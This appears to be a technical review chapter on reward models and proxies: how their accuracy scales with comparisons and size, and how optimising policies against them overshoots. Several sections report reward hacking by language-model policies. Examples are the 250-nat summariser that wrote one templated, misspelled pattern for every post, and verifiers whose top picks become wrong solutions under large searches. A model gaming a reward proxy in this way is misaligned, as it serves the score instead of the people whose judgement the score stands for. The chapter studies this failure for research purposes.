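Reusing data works much better in some other kinds of training. According to *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), reusing problems is highly effective when language models learn mathematics by reinforcement learning and good problems are scarce. The total number of training steps matters more than the number of different problems. A likely reason is that the policy makes a new attempt at the problem on each pass and gets a new verdict, whereas a reward model trains on the same two responses with the same label every time.

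Repeated passes can also make a proxy overconfident. If response A beat response B in their only comparison, the proxy can always reduce its loss by widening the gap between their scores, so each pass pushes the scores further apart based on a single judgement. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proposes a way to limit this without adding new judgements to the dataset. After each pass, the algorithm moves the labels towards the probabilities that the proxy now predicts. Scores for responses that appear often change quickly, and their labels stay close to the evidence. Scores for rarely seen responses hardly move, so their labels drift towards uncertainty and later passes have less effect on them.

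### A limit on what comparisons can teach

Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on how much any policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. In their model, every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ. The dataset holds M comparisons between these responses. When the policy has to choose, each response is available with probability p, regardless of its reward. The policy knows the data and may move up to K nats from a starting policy that ignores the labels. Its gain is the average gold reward of its choice minus μ, and this can be at most

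σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The policy is limited by how far it may move or by how much data it has, whichever limit is lower. The proof treats the two separately.

The limit on movement described earlier, σ√(2K), follows from a general inequality. The average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old policy. Here f is t times the response's reward above μ, where t is any positive number. The old policy chooses without regard to rewards, so the logarithm is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the average reward above μ is at most K/t + tσ²/2, and the lowest value of this expression is σ√(2K).

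The amount of data limits how much the policy can gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Rewards are independent, so the labels give no information about responses outside the dataset, and choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best available response in the dataset, or one outside it if every available response in the dataset is below average. Let Z be the gain from this ideal choice.

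Z is either zero or the largest amount by which an available response in the dataset exceeds μ. The value of e^(tZ) cannot be greater than the sum of the corresponding terms for all the candidates. The zero contributes 1 to this sum. There are on average at most 2pM available responses, and each contributes e^(t²σ²/2) on average, so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2). The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. Taking logarithms and dividing by t therefore gives

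average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its lowest value is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

With σ and p both equal to 1, the data limit is 3.77 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.16 for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data raises the limit by 37%, because the highest of a group of normally distributed rewards rises very slowly as the group grows.

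The limit also overstates what a policy can gain from comparisons, because Z assumes that the policy knows the exact reward of every response in the dataset, while comparisons show only which of two responses is better. Aouad and colleagues therefore also construct a policy that achieves a gain of the same order as the limit. It spends its M comparisons on every pair within a group of about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking if the labels are accurate. With 600 comparisons, it can rank 35 responses, and the best of them is on average 2.1 standard deviations above μ. With 300,000, it can rank 775, and the best averages about 3.2.

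A knockout tournament would use the comparisons more efficiently, since M matches find the best of M + 1 responses. But it requires choosing each pair after seeing earlier results, and Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work.

### Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons

To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues took prompts from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from chatbots. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the responses, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs for each prompt. Proxies of three sizes made one pass over between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each dataset size, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. They then fitted the curve

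a + b√(log M)

to the results for ten dataset sizes. They repeated the analysis with their simulated form of reinforcement learning. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that the curve accounts for.

| Proxy | Labels | R², best-of-n | R², simulated reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 1.7 billion | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |
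| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |

The returns to extra comparisons clearly diminish fast. For the smallest proxy with exact labels and best-of-n, a line in the number of comparisons, M, had an R² of only 0.571, and a line in √M had 0.803. The evidence for √(log M) as the precise formula is weaker, because a line in log M had an R² of 0.990 and fit slightly better than √(log M) when labels were noisy. Over this range of M, the log M and √(log M) curves can differ by only about 4% of the total rise if they agree at both ends. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

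The predictions of these two curves differ only modestly, even far beyond the data. At 15 million comparisons, a number researchers have used to train a preference model, the square-root curve predicts a further gain equal to 50% of the rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the logarithmic curve predicts 63%.

However, Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. They also updated the proxy once for every 600 comparisons, so the proxy with the smallest dataset had a single training step to turn a language model with a random output layer into a reward model, while the one with the largest had 500. Some of the improvement may come from the wider range of prompts or the additional steps. Gao and colleagues used repeated passes over the data to separate the effect of steps from that of data in their setup, but this experiment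 has no equivalent test.

The close fit also makes a threshold at 2,000 comparisons, like the one Gao and colleagues found, unlikely. If the gold reward had stayed flat up to 2,000, a smooth curve starting at 600 should have fitted less well. The Qwen3 models are much more recent than the GPT-3 models used in 2022, and better pretraining may have let the proxies learn from fewer examples. This explanation is untested, because the experiments also differ in other ways, including the prompts and the gold model.

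Each proxy has its own values of a and b, so proxies of every size can have a high R² and still reach different gold rewards. The appendix plots the peaks for each size separately. The statistical tests compare different curves for the same proxy, not whether a larger proxy reached a higher peak, and the theory has no term for proxy size. The better evidence on how size and data interact is still Gao and colleagues' finding that, above their threshold, larger proxies generally gained more from additional comparisons.

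For noisy labels, the experimental results matter more than the theorem. Aouad and colleagues prove that random label errors leave the order of growth unchanged, but they subtract from the guaranteed gain an allowance for responses that the errors put in the wrong order. If rewards are normally distributed and noise reverses a third of the labels, as in the experiment, this allowance stays above one standard deviation until there are more than 10³⁰ comparisons. For any realistic dataset, the proof therefore guarantees no more than the gain from choosing the winner of a single comparison. The proxies did far better, with peaks that kept rising in the predicted pattern up to 300,000 comparisons.

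### What happens when a proxy can generalise

The theory assumes that rewards are independent, so a proxy cannot learn about responses outside its dataset. Aouad and colleagues tested the proxies on prompts that they had not used for training, so all the test responses were outside the dataset. Every gain in the experiment therefore came from generalisation, which the theory rules out.

Suppose the gold reward depends only on length, measured in standard deviations from the average, and the proxy only has to learn whether longer or shorter responses are better. It can learn this from one accurate comparison between a long response and a short one. It can then rank any set of responses correctly, and best-of-8,192 will gain about 3.8 standard deviations, which is above the theoretical limit of 1.48 for one comparison with σ and p equal to 1.

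Real rewards depend on many features, and learning how much each one matters takes more data. But once a proxy has learned a feature, it can apply it to new responses and prompts. The useful amount of data then depends on how many features the proxy still has to learn, so counting the responses in the dataset can greatly underestimate how much the proxy learns from the comparisons.

Generalisation also creates a risk that the theory leaves out. A neural network extends what it has learned to unfamiliar responses and may be wrong about them. The proxy that learned "longer is better" from ordinary answers would give its highest scores to extremely long ones. In the theory, the best possible proxy gives every unseen response the average score, μ, because it has no evidence about them. More generally, the expected gold reward of any choice equals its expected proxy score, so optimising too hard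 wastes effort but doesn't make the responses worse. By assuming independence, the theory therefore underestimates both how much a small dataset can teach and how much harm strong optimisation can do.

The experiment's numbers also fit the theory less closely than the R² values suggest. By the usual formula, best-of-8,192 moves the policy about 8 nats, which limits the gain to 4.0 standard deviations if σ is 1. With p equal to 1, the limit set by the amount of data passes that level at about 1,500 comparisons. More comparisons no longer raise the theoretical ceiling beyond this point, yet the measured peaks kept rising up to 300,000. This does not contradict the theorem, because a gain can grow while staying below the ceiling, but the ceiling alone did not predict the growth that Aouad and colleagues measured. The policy that ranks a group of responses would keep benefiting from more data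 until about 4.5 million comparisons at the same KL divergence.

The assumption that rewards are normally distributed seems less of a problem. Aouad and colleagues found that the distribution of gold scores for each of four test prompts had a longer tail on the low side. The upper limit requires only that very high rewards be rare enough, not that the distribution be exactly normal.

### How hard to optimise against a small dataset

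Taken literally, the theory implies that the policy should move no further than log(1 + 2pM) nats. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit by about 0.69 nats, which for best-of-n means doubling n.

The advice is much less precise than it looks, because the upper limit and the ranking construction level off at very different distances. The table converts both distances into numbers of best-of-n samples using the usual formula, again with σ and p equal to 1.

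| Comparisons | Upper limit on gain | Samples at which the limit stops rising | Gain from a full ranking | Samples at which that gain stops rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.77 | about 3,300 | 2.1 | about 90 |
| 10,000 | 4.45 | about 54,000 | 2.6 | about 380 |
| 300,000 | 5.16 | about 1.6 million | 3.2 | about 2,100 |

With 300,000 comparisons, the two stopping points differ by a factor of nearly 800. In the theory, a team could choose the larger number, because the only downside of extra optimisation is the computation it uses. With a real proxy, extra optimisation can also lower the gold reward, as the overoptimisation laws describe, so the larger number is not a safe target. The general direction of the advice is sound, because Gao and colleagues found less overoptimisation when they trained the same 12-million-parameter proxy on more data.

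The theory is also little help when a team plans to optimise only lightly. Best-of-16 moves the policy 1.8 nats, and the theory's limit for a given amount of data exceeds that after three comparisons, so almost any dataset would be large enough. But Gao and colleagues' proxies were still close to chance with hundreds of times as many comparisons, partly because a real proxy has to learn to judge responses to many different prompts, while the theory covers a single list of responses.

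Aouad and colleagues could find the best n in their experiment because they had the gold reward for every test response. Their curve therefore shows how a proxy performs when its user knows when to stop optimising. A team working with human judgement would need to use some of its labelling budget to compare responses from different stages of optimisation and find that point. With a small dataset, this leaves fewer labels for training the proxy. But if training on another few thousand pairs would barely raise the peak, those labels may be more useful for locating it.

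## Proxies checked against human raters and known answers

Experiments with a gold model can't show whether people would see the same decline. Three experiments from 2020 to 2022 instead checked proxies against people's choices between summaries, people's choices between an assistant's replies, and the known answers to school mathematics problems.

### Human preference rises, then falls

In their 2020 summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues tested how far a policy could optimise one of their earlier reward models before the reward model's scores became useless. This proxy had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 47,145 comparisons, about three-quarters of the number used for the final version. They trained several policies against it with PPO, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written for their own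 posts.

Raters liked the summaries better after light optimisation. With more optimisation, their preference dropped below what the proxy predicted, and eventually the proxy's scores became negatively correlated with their choices. Gao and colleagues later measured the same rise and fall with a gold model in place of human raters, and the earlier human ratings show that this result does not depend on using a network as the judge.

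The size of the penalty strongly affected how far a policy moved from its starting point. The policy ended 3.8 nats away with β at 0.10 and 19 nats away with β at 0.05. The most heavily optimised policy moved 250 nats. Summaries were limited to 48 tokens, so this is more than 5 nats per token, which means that its typical token was over 150 times as probable as under the original policy.

The proxy's training data contained nothing like this. Only 2,599 of the comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy had moved 1.8 nats. The strongest best-of-n samples in the data came from best-of-63, at 3.2 nats. The final reward models were trained on a wider range, including about 12,000 comparisons with summaries from policies at 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy moved 18 nats, which is within that range, and raters preferred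 its summaries to those written by the Reddit users 61% of the time.

At 250 nats, the policy wrote bizarre summaries that fitted every post into one pattern that scored well. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", went on to the supposed harm to his fitness, and ended with an obscene complaint about "this policy" and a plea for help. The summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a colleague who watched Netflix at work used nearly the same wording, including the misspellings. Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still gave the rough gist of each post.

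Tests of the final reward models suggest a source for some of the pattern. About two-thirds of the posts concerned relationships, and a good summary of such a post often includes a request for advice. Stiennon and colleagues took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where such a request is out of place, and added "What should I do?" to the human-written summaries. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the altered version about 66% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model about 25% of the time. A proxy with the smaller model's bias would reward a policy for ending every summary with a request for advice.

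Greater size did not reduce every bias. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time. The smaller reward model scored the shorter version higher 64% of the time and the larger one 66%, so both undervalued brevity by a similar amount. The larger model did worse at comparing a post's title with the same title repeated twice. It scored the single title higher only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller model.

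A policy's summaries become harder to judge long before it reaches 250 nats. The table shows how often three kinds of judge agreed with a rater when both summaries came from the same policy.

| Policy that wrote the summaries | Another rater | Proxy of 6.7 billion | Proxy of 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, before reinforcement learning | 68.6% | 70.8% | 65.8% |
| 6.7 billion, before reinforcement learning | 70.8% | 69.7% | 67.5% |
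| 6.7 billion, after reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 62.3% | 57.4% |

In each case the larger proxy did about as well as a second rater, and the smaller one did about 3 points worse. After reinforcement learning, agreement fell for both proxies and the second rater, probably because the summaries had become more alike in quality, though the raters' figure in the last row has a standard error of nearly 6 points. A proxy's falling accuracy on optimised outputs is therefore not entirely due to flaws in the proxy.

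A learned proxy still did much better than a simple formula. ROUGE, an older automatic measure, scores a summary by the words it shares with a human-written one. It agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from policies before reinforcement learning and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, afterwards. Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-n sampling, with n up to 2,048, using ROUGE and each of three reward models to choose the summary. Quality peaked at a smaller n and a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, including the earlier one with 1.3 billion parameters.

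### What a doubling of size or data is worth

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8 points. The second figure can be roughly checked against the table above. Going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters is 2.4 doublings, which should add about 4.2 points, and the differences in the table are 5.0, 2.2 and 4.9.

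At these rates, doubling the model's size raises accuracy as much as tripling the data. A team with 64,000 comparisons would need about 200,000 to get the same improvement without a larger model. The trend must flatten at some point, because the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was already close to the accuracy of a single rater.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found the opposite order in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained seven reward models, which they called preference models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations, mostly with 52-billion-parameter assistants, and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more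 harmful one. The main dataset held about 140,000 comparisons.

Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of both size and data. For a preference model with P parameters and D comparisons, the fit is

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / (8 × 10⁴)).

The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, which is usual in this field, a doubling adds 0.693 times the coefficient, so doubling the parameters raises accuracy by 0.49 points and doubling the comparisons raises it by 1.04. With base 10, the gains would be 0.21 and 0.45 points. With either base, doubling the data raises accuracy a little over twice as much as doubling the model size, so a team would need a model more than four times as large to match the gain from twice as many comparisons.

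If the logarithms are natural, the two projects found nearly the same gain from doubling the data (1.1 and 1.04 points) but different gains from doubling model size (1.8 and 0.49 points).

Noisier labels can explain only a small part of this. Suppose each label is wrong at random with probability ε. A proxy that picks the better response with probability a then agrees with the label with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)a, so the measured improvement is the real improvement multiplied by 1 − 2ε. The 72% agreement between raters in the summarisation project implies an ε of about 0.17 and a factor of 0.66. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. If both groups were equally reliable, ε was about 0.25 and the factor 0.51. With labels this noisy, the summarisation project's gain from size would fall from 1.8 points to about 1.4, still nearly three times what Bai and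 colleagues found. The gain from data would shrink by the same proportion, so the noise could not change which gain is larger.

A difference in the tasks is a better explanation. Judging a summary mostly means checking it against a post, using criteria that the researchers wrote down and taught to their raters. Larger language models read better, so extra size helps directly. Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful, in conversations on any subject. A network of any size has to learn what these particular people prefer from more comparisons, because it can't learn that from pretraining.

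One result supports this explanation. When Bai and colleagues used the summarisation comparisons, accuracy no longer followed a simple trend. The models came from the same series, so the data must have made the difference. Particular judgements can change sharply with model size, as the "What should I do?" test showed, and an average over many of them need not rise smoothly.

Differences in method could also affect the comparison. Bai and colleagues estimated the effect of data by tracking each model's accuracy over a single training run at a fixed learning rate. They also first trained their models on other preference data, which may have helped small models more than large ones. Their largest model was 4,000 times the size of their smallest, against about 80 times in the summarisation project, so their slope averages over much smaller and much larger networks. No one has varied these factors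 one at a time, so neither ranking of size and data can safely be applied to a new task. Both rankings are also based on accuracy on a fixed test set, which poorly predicts how a proxy behaves under optimisation.

### Training against one preference model and scoring with another

Bai and colleagues tested their preference models under optimisation. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been slow and expensive, so they split their comparisons in half and trained separate preference models on each half. They then trained a policy using a model from the first half and scored its outputs with a model from the second, which had no influence on the training. If the first model's score rises and the second's doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting errors that only the first model makes.

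The two scores agreed closely at first and then separated, with the second model giving the lower score. In a run with 52-billion-parameter preference models, they stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. For much of training, the score also rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as expected for small changes to a policy. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that the changes stayed small for most of training.

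To study size, Bai and colleagues trained policies of all seven sizes twice, once with a 52-billion-parameter preference model and once with a preference model of the policy's own size. Policies of the same size therefore differed only in the proxy they learned from. Those trained with small preference models eventually did poorly when scored by a 52-billion-parameter model trained on the other half of the data. They concluded that larger preference models are more robust.

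The conclusion is plausible, but the test favours large models in two ways. Nearly all the comparisons were between replies from assistants with 52 billion parameters, so replies from small policies were unfamiliar to every preference model. Some of the runs with small models also became unstable and ended early. The scorer had the same size and pretraining as the large proxy, so it probably shared more errors with that proxy than with the small ones.

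Splitting the data generally reveals errors that come from the particular sample of comparisons. If a network is too small to distinguish a thorough answer from a padded one, a second network of the same size will probably make the same mistake, and the gap between their scores will stay small. Both halves also came from the same crowdworkers, so a mistake common among those workers would not show up either. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that correlated failures make the experiment inconclusive.

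Bai and colleagues therefore also asked crowdworkers to compare versions of a policy from different points in training. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a policy that scores 1 point higher on the preference model's scale should win 73% of comparisons. Crowdworkers found that the policies improved a great deal during training, but the improvement did not match the preference model's predictions. The researchers attribute the preference model's unreliability at high scores to a lack of comparisons between very good replies.

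They addressed this by collecting new comparisons from their latest policies roughly every week and retraining. To check that this did more than enlarge the dataset, they trained two preference models of the same size on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only replies from the original assistant. The other used equal shares from the original assistant, from best-of-n selection (usually with n at 16) and from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the second model, so the choice of which replies to label mattered even when the number of labels did not change.

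### Verifiers for school mathematics

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained networks called verifiers to predict whether a solution is correct rather than whether people would like it. A verifier otherwise works like a reward model in best-of-n.

The OpenAI researchers collected 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. They trained a language model, the generator, on 7,500 of them and had it write 100 solutions to each, for 750,000 in total. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right. When contractors solved a sample of the problems again, their answers disagreed on only 1.7%, so these labels were far less noisy than human preferences between summaries.

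Labels based on final answers still contained a different kind of error, because a solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In one published example, a verifier gave such a solution a low score. That score counted as a mistake under the labelling rule, though a teacher would probably also have marked the solution down.

With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, the share of test problems solved rose as the number of candidates per problem grew to 400, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. By the usual formula, picking the best of 400 candidates gives a KL divergence of only 5 nats from the original policy, so this proxy began to fail after modest optimisation, even though its training labels were nearly free of human disagreement.

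A scoring error that rarely affects a small search can often decide the result of a large one. Suppose one solution in a thousand is wrong but scores higher than any correct solution. The chance of including at least one such solution is about 10% among 100 candidates, 33% among 400, and 96% among 3,200. Meanwhile, the benefit of a larger search shrinks, because most problems that the generator can solve already have a correct solution among the first few hundred candidates.

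Voting reduces the damage by taking the most common final answer among several of the highest-scoring solutions, instead of returning only the top one. A single wrong solution that the verifier scores highly has little effect unless others reach the same wrong answer. The best number of solutions to include in the vote was between three and five with 100 candidates, and about 30 with 3,200. Voting works for arithmetic because different solutions can share an answer, but two good summaries of a post rarely match word for word.

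When the verifier was trained on few problems, using it to choose among solutions was no better than having the generator write just one. Cobbe and colleagues think the verifier memorised the correct answer to each training problem before it learned to recognise sound reasoning. All 100 solutions to a problem share one correct answer, so the 750,000 labels covered only 7,500 answers, and the data was less varied than the number of labels suggests.

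Better training reduced this problem without a larger network. A verifier that predicted correctness only at the end of a solution soon began to overfit. One that made a prediction after every token learned more slowly at first but eventually did better. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, made the first kind of verifier perform about as well as the second.

The results on model size favour small proxies more than the results for human preferences do. On the full dataset, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter generator that wrote a single solution. When Cobbe and colleagues varied the generator and verifier sizes separately, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspect that verifiers often relied on fairly coarse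 signs of a bad solution instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly, which would explain why a small verifier could work well.

This is a reason for a team with a fixed number of parameters to put most of them in the generator, but it does not show that a small verifier is as good as a large one. A better generator produces a larger share of correct candidates, so even a random choice succeeds more often, and a coarse verifier has fewer mistakes to catch. Cobbe and colleagues generally used 100 candidates, well short of the 400 at which the 6-billion-parameter verifier began to do harm. A verifier that relies on coarse signs may do well with 100 candidates but fail with many more, and the comparison of sizes did not test this.

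### A trained verifier and a prompted one

A language model can verify solutions without special training if prompted to do so. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured how much training adds at a fixed model size. They compared prompted and trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Both versions were generative judges, which wrote out their reasoning about a solution and ended with a yes or no on its correctness. Each can judge a solution several times, and the solution's score is the average probability of "yes".

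To train one version of the verifier, Singhi and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter model solve the training problems, then had GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, check each result against the correct solution. They kept only the checks that reached the right verdict, balanced the yes and no verdicts, and trained the smaller model to write similar checks. Solving the same share of test problems took up to 16 times less computation with the trained verifier than with the prompted one.

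The two networks were the same size, so capacity cannot explain this difference. The prompted model was undertrained for the task, and using much more computation at the time of judging partly made up for that. The factor of 16 is the largest reduction in computation, not a typical one, and it excludes the computation used for training. The trained verifier also learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so the result does not show what the same network could have learned only from labels marking answers right or wrong.

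Even the trained verifier took a lot of computation compared with using none. Singhi and colleagues count one written check as taking twice as much computation as one solution, so checking a solution 32 times takes 64 times as much as writing it. With the same computation, a team could write many more solutions and take the most common answer. The trained verifier needed 8 times as much computation to match this vote, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. The vote stopped improving at around 128 solutions. Voting has no learned score that could wrongly favor a bad solution, as the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues does, but it also cannot pick out a correct answer that the generator rarely reaches. The trained verifier helped most on the hardest problems, where its relative improvement over voting reached 30%.

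## What larger preference models learn and smaller ones do not

Extra size helped Stiennon and colleagues' reward models more than it helped those of Bai and colleagues, so the value of size may depend on what a reward model has to judge. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, tracked different kinds of judgement separately. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the same roughly 15 million comparisons.

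Wang and colleagues used votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, instead of paying people to label a large number of comparisons. For each question, they randomly picked two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes, plus an extra vote if the asker had accepted the answer) and labelled the one with more votes as better. Most of the questions concern programming or mathematics, but the models learned preferences that also apply elsewhere. A 7-billion-parameter preference model trained only on the mathematics site correctly predicted people's choices between chatbot answers about 63% of the time, as well as one trained on the whole network.

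### Three kinds of test

Wang and colleagues measured the loss on twelve sets of test pairs as training went on, and sorted the sets into three groups.

| Group | Example of a pair | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | A sound answer and one with a factual error inserted | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Objective | A correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem | No improvement on any set | Slight improvement on some sets, worse on harder ones | Improved on every set |
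| Subjective | Two chatbot answers, one of which a user preferred | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

All three models trained on the same comparisons, so the table helps to separate a shortage of data from a limit on size. On adversarial tests, the smallest model kept improving as the data grew, which means it had been short of data. On objective tests, training on 15 million comparisons improved the 72-billion-parameter model but not the smallest one, so more comparisons of the same kind would probably not have helped the smallest model. The same training made the 7-billion-parameter model worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on one set of programming problems.

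A likely reason is that many adversarial pairs contain an off-topic or incomplete answer, which a proxy can detect by comparing the answer with the question. Choosing between two plausible answers about chemistry requires knowing some chemistry or working out the answer, and forum votes teach little of either. The largest model probably gained the knowledge in pretraining and learned from the votes to use it. The smaller models may therefore be limited by a lack of knowledge rather than by their number of layers, but this experiment can't distinguish the two.

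### More votes or better comparisons

The kind of comparison matters too. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained proxies on existing preference datasets, with and without prior training on the forum votes. The table shows the accuracy of the proxies trained without the votes, corrected for answer length and formatting. The smaller dataset, HelpSteer2, has about 7,000 comparisons, and the larger one, from the RLHFlow project, has about 800,000. Guessing would score 50%.

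| Test | 7 billion, 7,000 comparisons | 72 billion, 7,000 comparisons | 7 billion, 800,000 comparisons | 72 billion, 800,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 56.3% | 57.7% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6% | 70.2% | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| Short programs (MBPP-Plus) | 72.2% | 70.5% | 75.1% | 82.3% |
| Mathematics (PPE) | 71.0% | 69.9% | 79.0% | 79.4% |
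| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 70.7% | 72.8% | 76.6% | 87.8% |
| People's choices between chatbots | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.2% | 68.1% |

The graduate science results come closest to showing a limit set by model size. The 7-billion-parameter model scored between 55% and 58% whichever dataset it was trained on, whether or not it had trained on forum votes first. But the 72-billion-parameter model did little better when trained on 7,000 comparisons, so size alone was not enough. In mathematics, the small model trained on 800,000 comparisons matched the large one on one test but fell 11 points short on the other, even though both tests draw on the same collection of problems. A single benchmark can therefore be a poor guide to whether a small proxy can judge mathematics.

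The larger model's advantage was greater with the bigger dataset on seven of the eight objective tests. The exception was a reasoning test on which both models scored above 95% with 800,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern in much smaller proxies, which suggests that a team with little data may gain little from a large proxy. But the two datasets also come from different sources, so the number of comparisons may not be the only cause.

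### A sudden improvement late in training

For most of the 72-billion-parameter model's training, the loss fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. After about 12.6 million comparisons, it dropped suddenly. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the network's weights, spiked at the same moment and then settled. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences.

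The model saw each comparison only once, so it could not have lowered its loss by memorising pairs. If the team had stopped at 12 million comparisons, about 80% of the way through, they would have missed the drop, and nothing in the smooth curve would have led them to expect it. By that measure, the model was still undertrained after 12 million comparisons, even though that is far more than most reward models receive.

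It is less clear how much the drop improves the model. Wang and colleagues describe it in a single run at one size, and they suggest only that it might improve judgement on other kinds of text. They also trained versions of the model from 5, 10 and 15 million comparisons further on human preference data. Starting from the 5 million version already brought substantial gains, and with the later versions, accuracy improved most consistently on objective tests. The drop falls between the 10 and 15 million versions, but these also differ by 5 million comparisons, so the experiment doesn't isolate the drop's effect.

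### Why the subjective results stayed flat

On subjective tests, the loss soon levelled off or rose, and the 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues think the cause is style. Early in training, their proxies relied too much on length, picking the better answer 82% of the time when it was longer but only 57% when it was shorter. More data and larger models reduced this bias. If the raters in a test reward long, heavily formatted answers, a proxy that no longer favours them will not appear to improve.

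To test this, they fitted a combined score to the raters' choices,

αD + β · Z,

where D is the gap between the proxy's two scores, and Z holds the differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. The second term accounts for the raters' taste in style, so what remains is a fairer measure of the proxy. With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on choices by users of LMArena, though it remained slightly behind on labels from GPT-4. The correction had little effect on HelpSteer2, for which trained annotators followed written guidelines. Even with the correction, more training data did not improve the results. Style therefore explains part of why size seemed not to help, but not why more data failed to help, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

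Some of the proxy's apparent errors were mistakes by the raters. In one LMArena pair, the question was whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. The user preferred an answer that claimed to prove it. The other answer gave a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The proxy scored the counterexample at 0.76 and the false proof at −1.84, so it gave the correct answer a 93% probability of being preferred. Because the user chose the false proof, this prediction adds 2.67 to the loss, nearly four times what a 50% prediction would add. Wang and colleagues chose this example to support their argument, so it does not show how common such mistakes are.

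The loss can also rise because a proxy becomes more confident, even if its choices get no worse. Suppose a proxy agrees with the raters on 65% of pairs. Its loss is 0.65 if the gap between its scores is always 0.62, and 0.83 if the gap is always 2. Using α to rescale the gaps to fit the raters removes this effect, but the corrected results still did not improve with more data.

Best-of-256 sampling, about 4.5 nats of optimisation, gives stronger evidence that the choice of test matters. Wang and colleagues used their proxies to select answers from a 7-billion-parameter policy, then scored those answers on two public benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. As training went on, the proxies selected shorter answers. Scores improved until about 10 million comparisons on Arena Hard, where the judge's instructions favour concise answers. On AlpacaEval, where the instructions are only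 to pick the best output "from a human perspective", the 72-billion-parameter proxy did best after just 600,000 comparisons, so the same proxy seemed to be improving on one benchmark while getting worse on the other.

Forum votes, then, left out part of what the raters wanted, and the proxy had not simply become worse. A 7-billion-parameter proxy trained on 800,000 forum pairs matched 62.8% of LMArena users' choices. One trained on RLHFlow's 800,000 comparisons matched 65.5% without the style correction, so higher agreement was possible on this test. The forum votes were also useful preparation, since training the 72-billion-parameter model on them before a dataset of about 100,000 comparisons raised its agreement with LMArena users from 62.1% to 64.5%.

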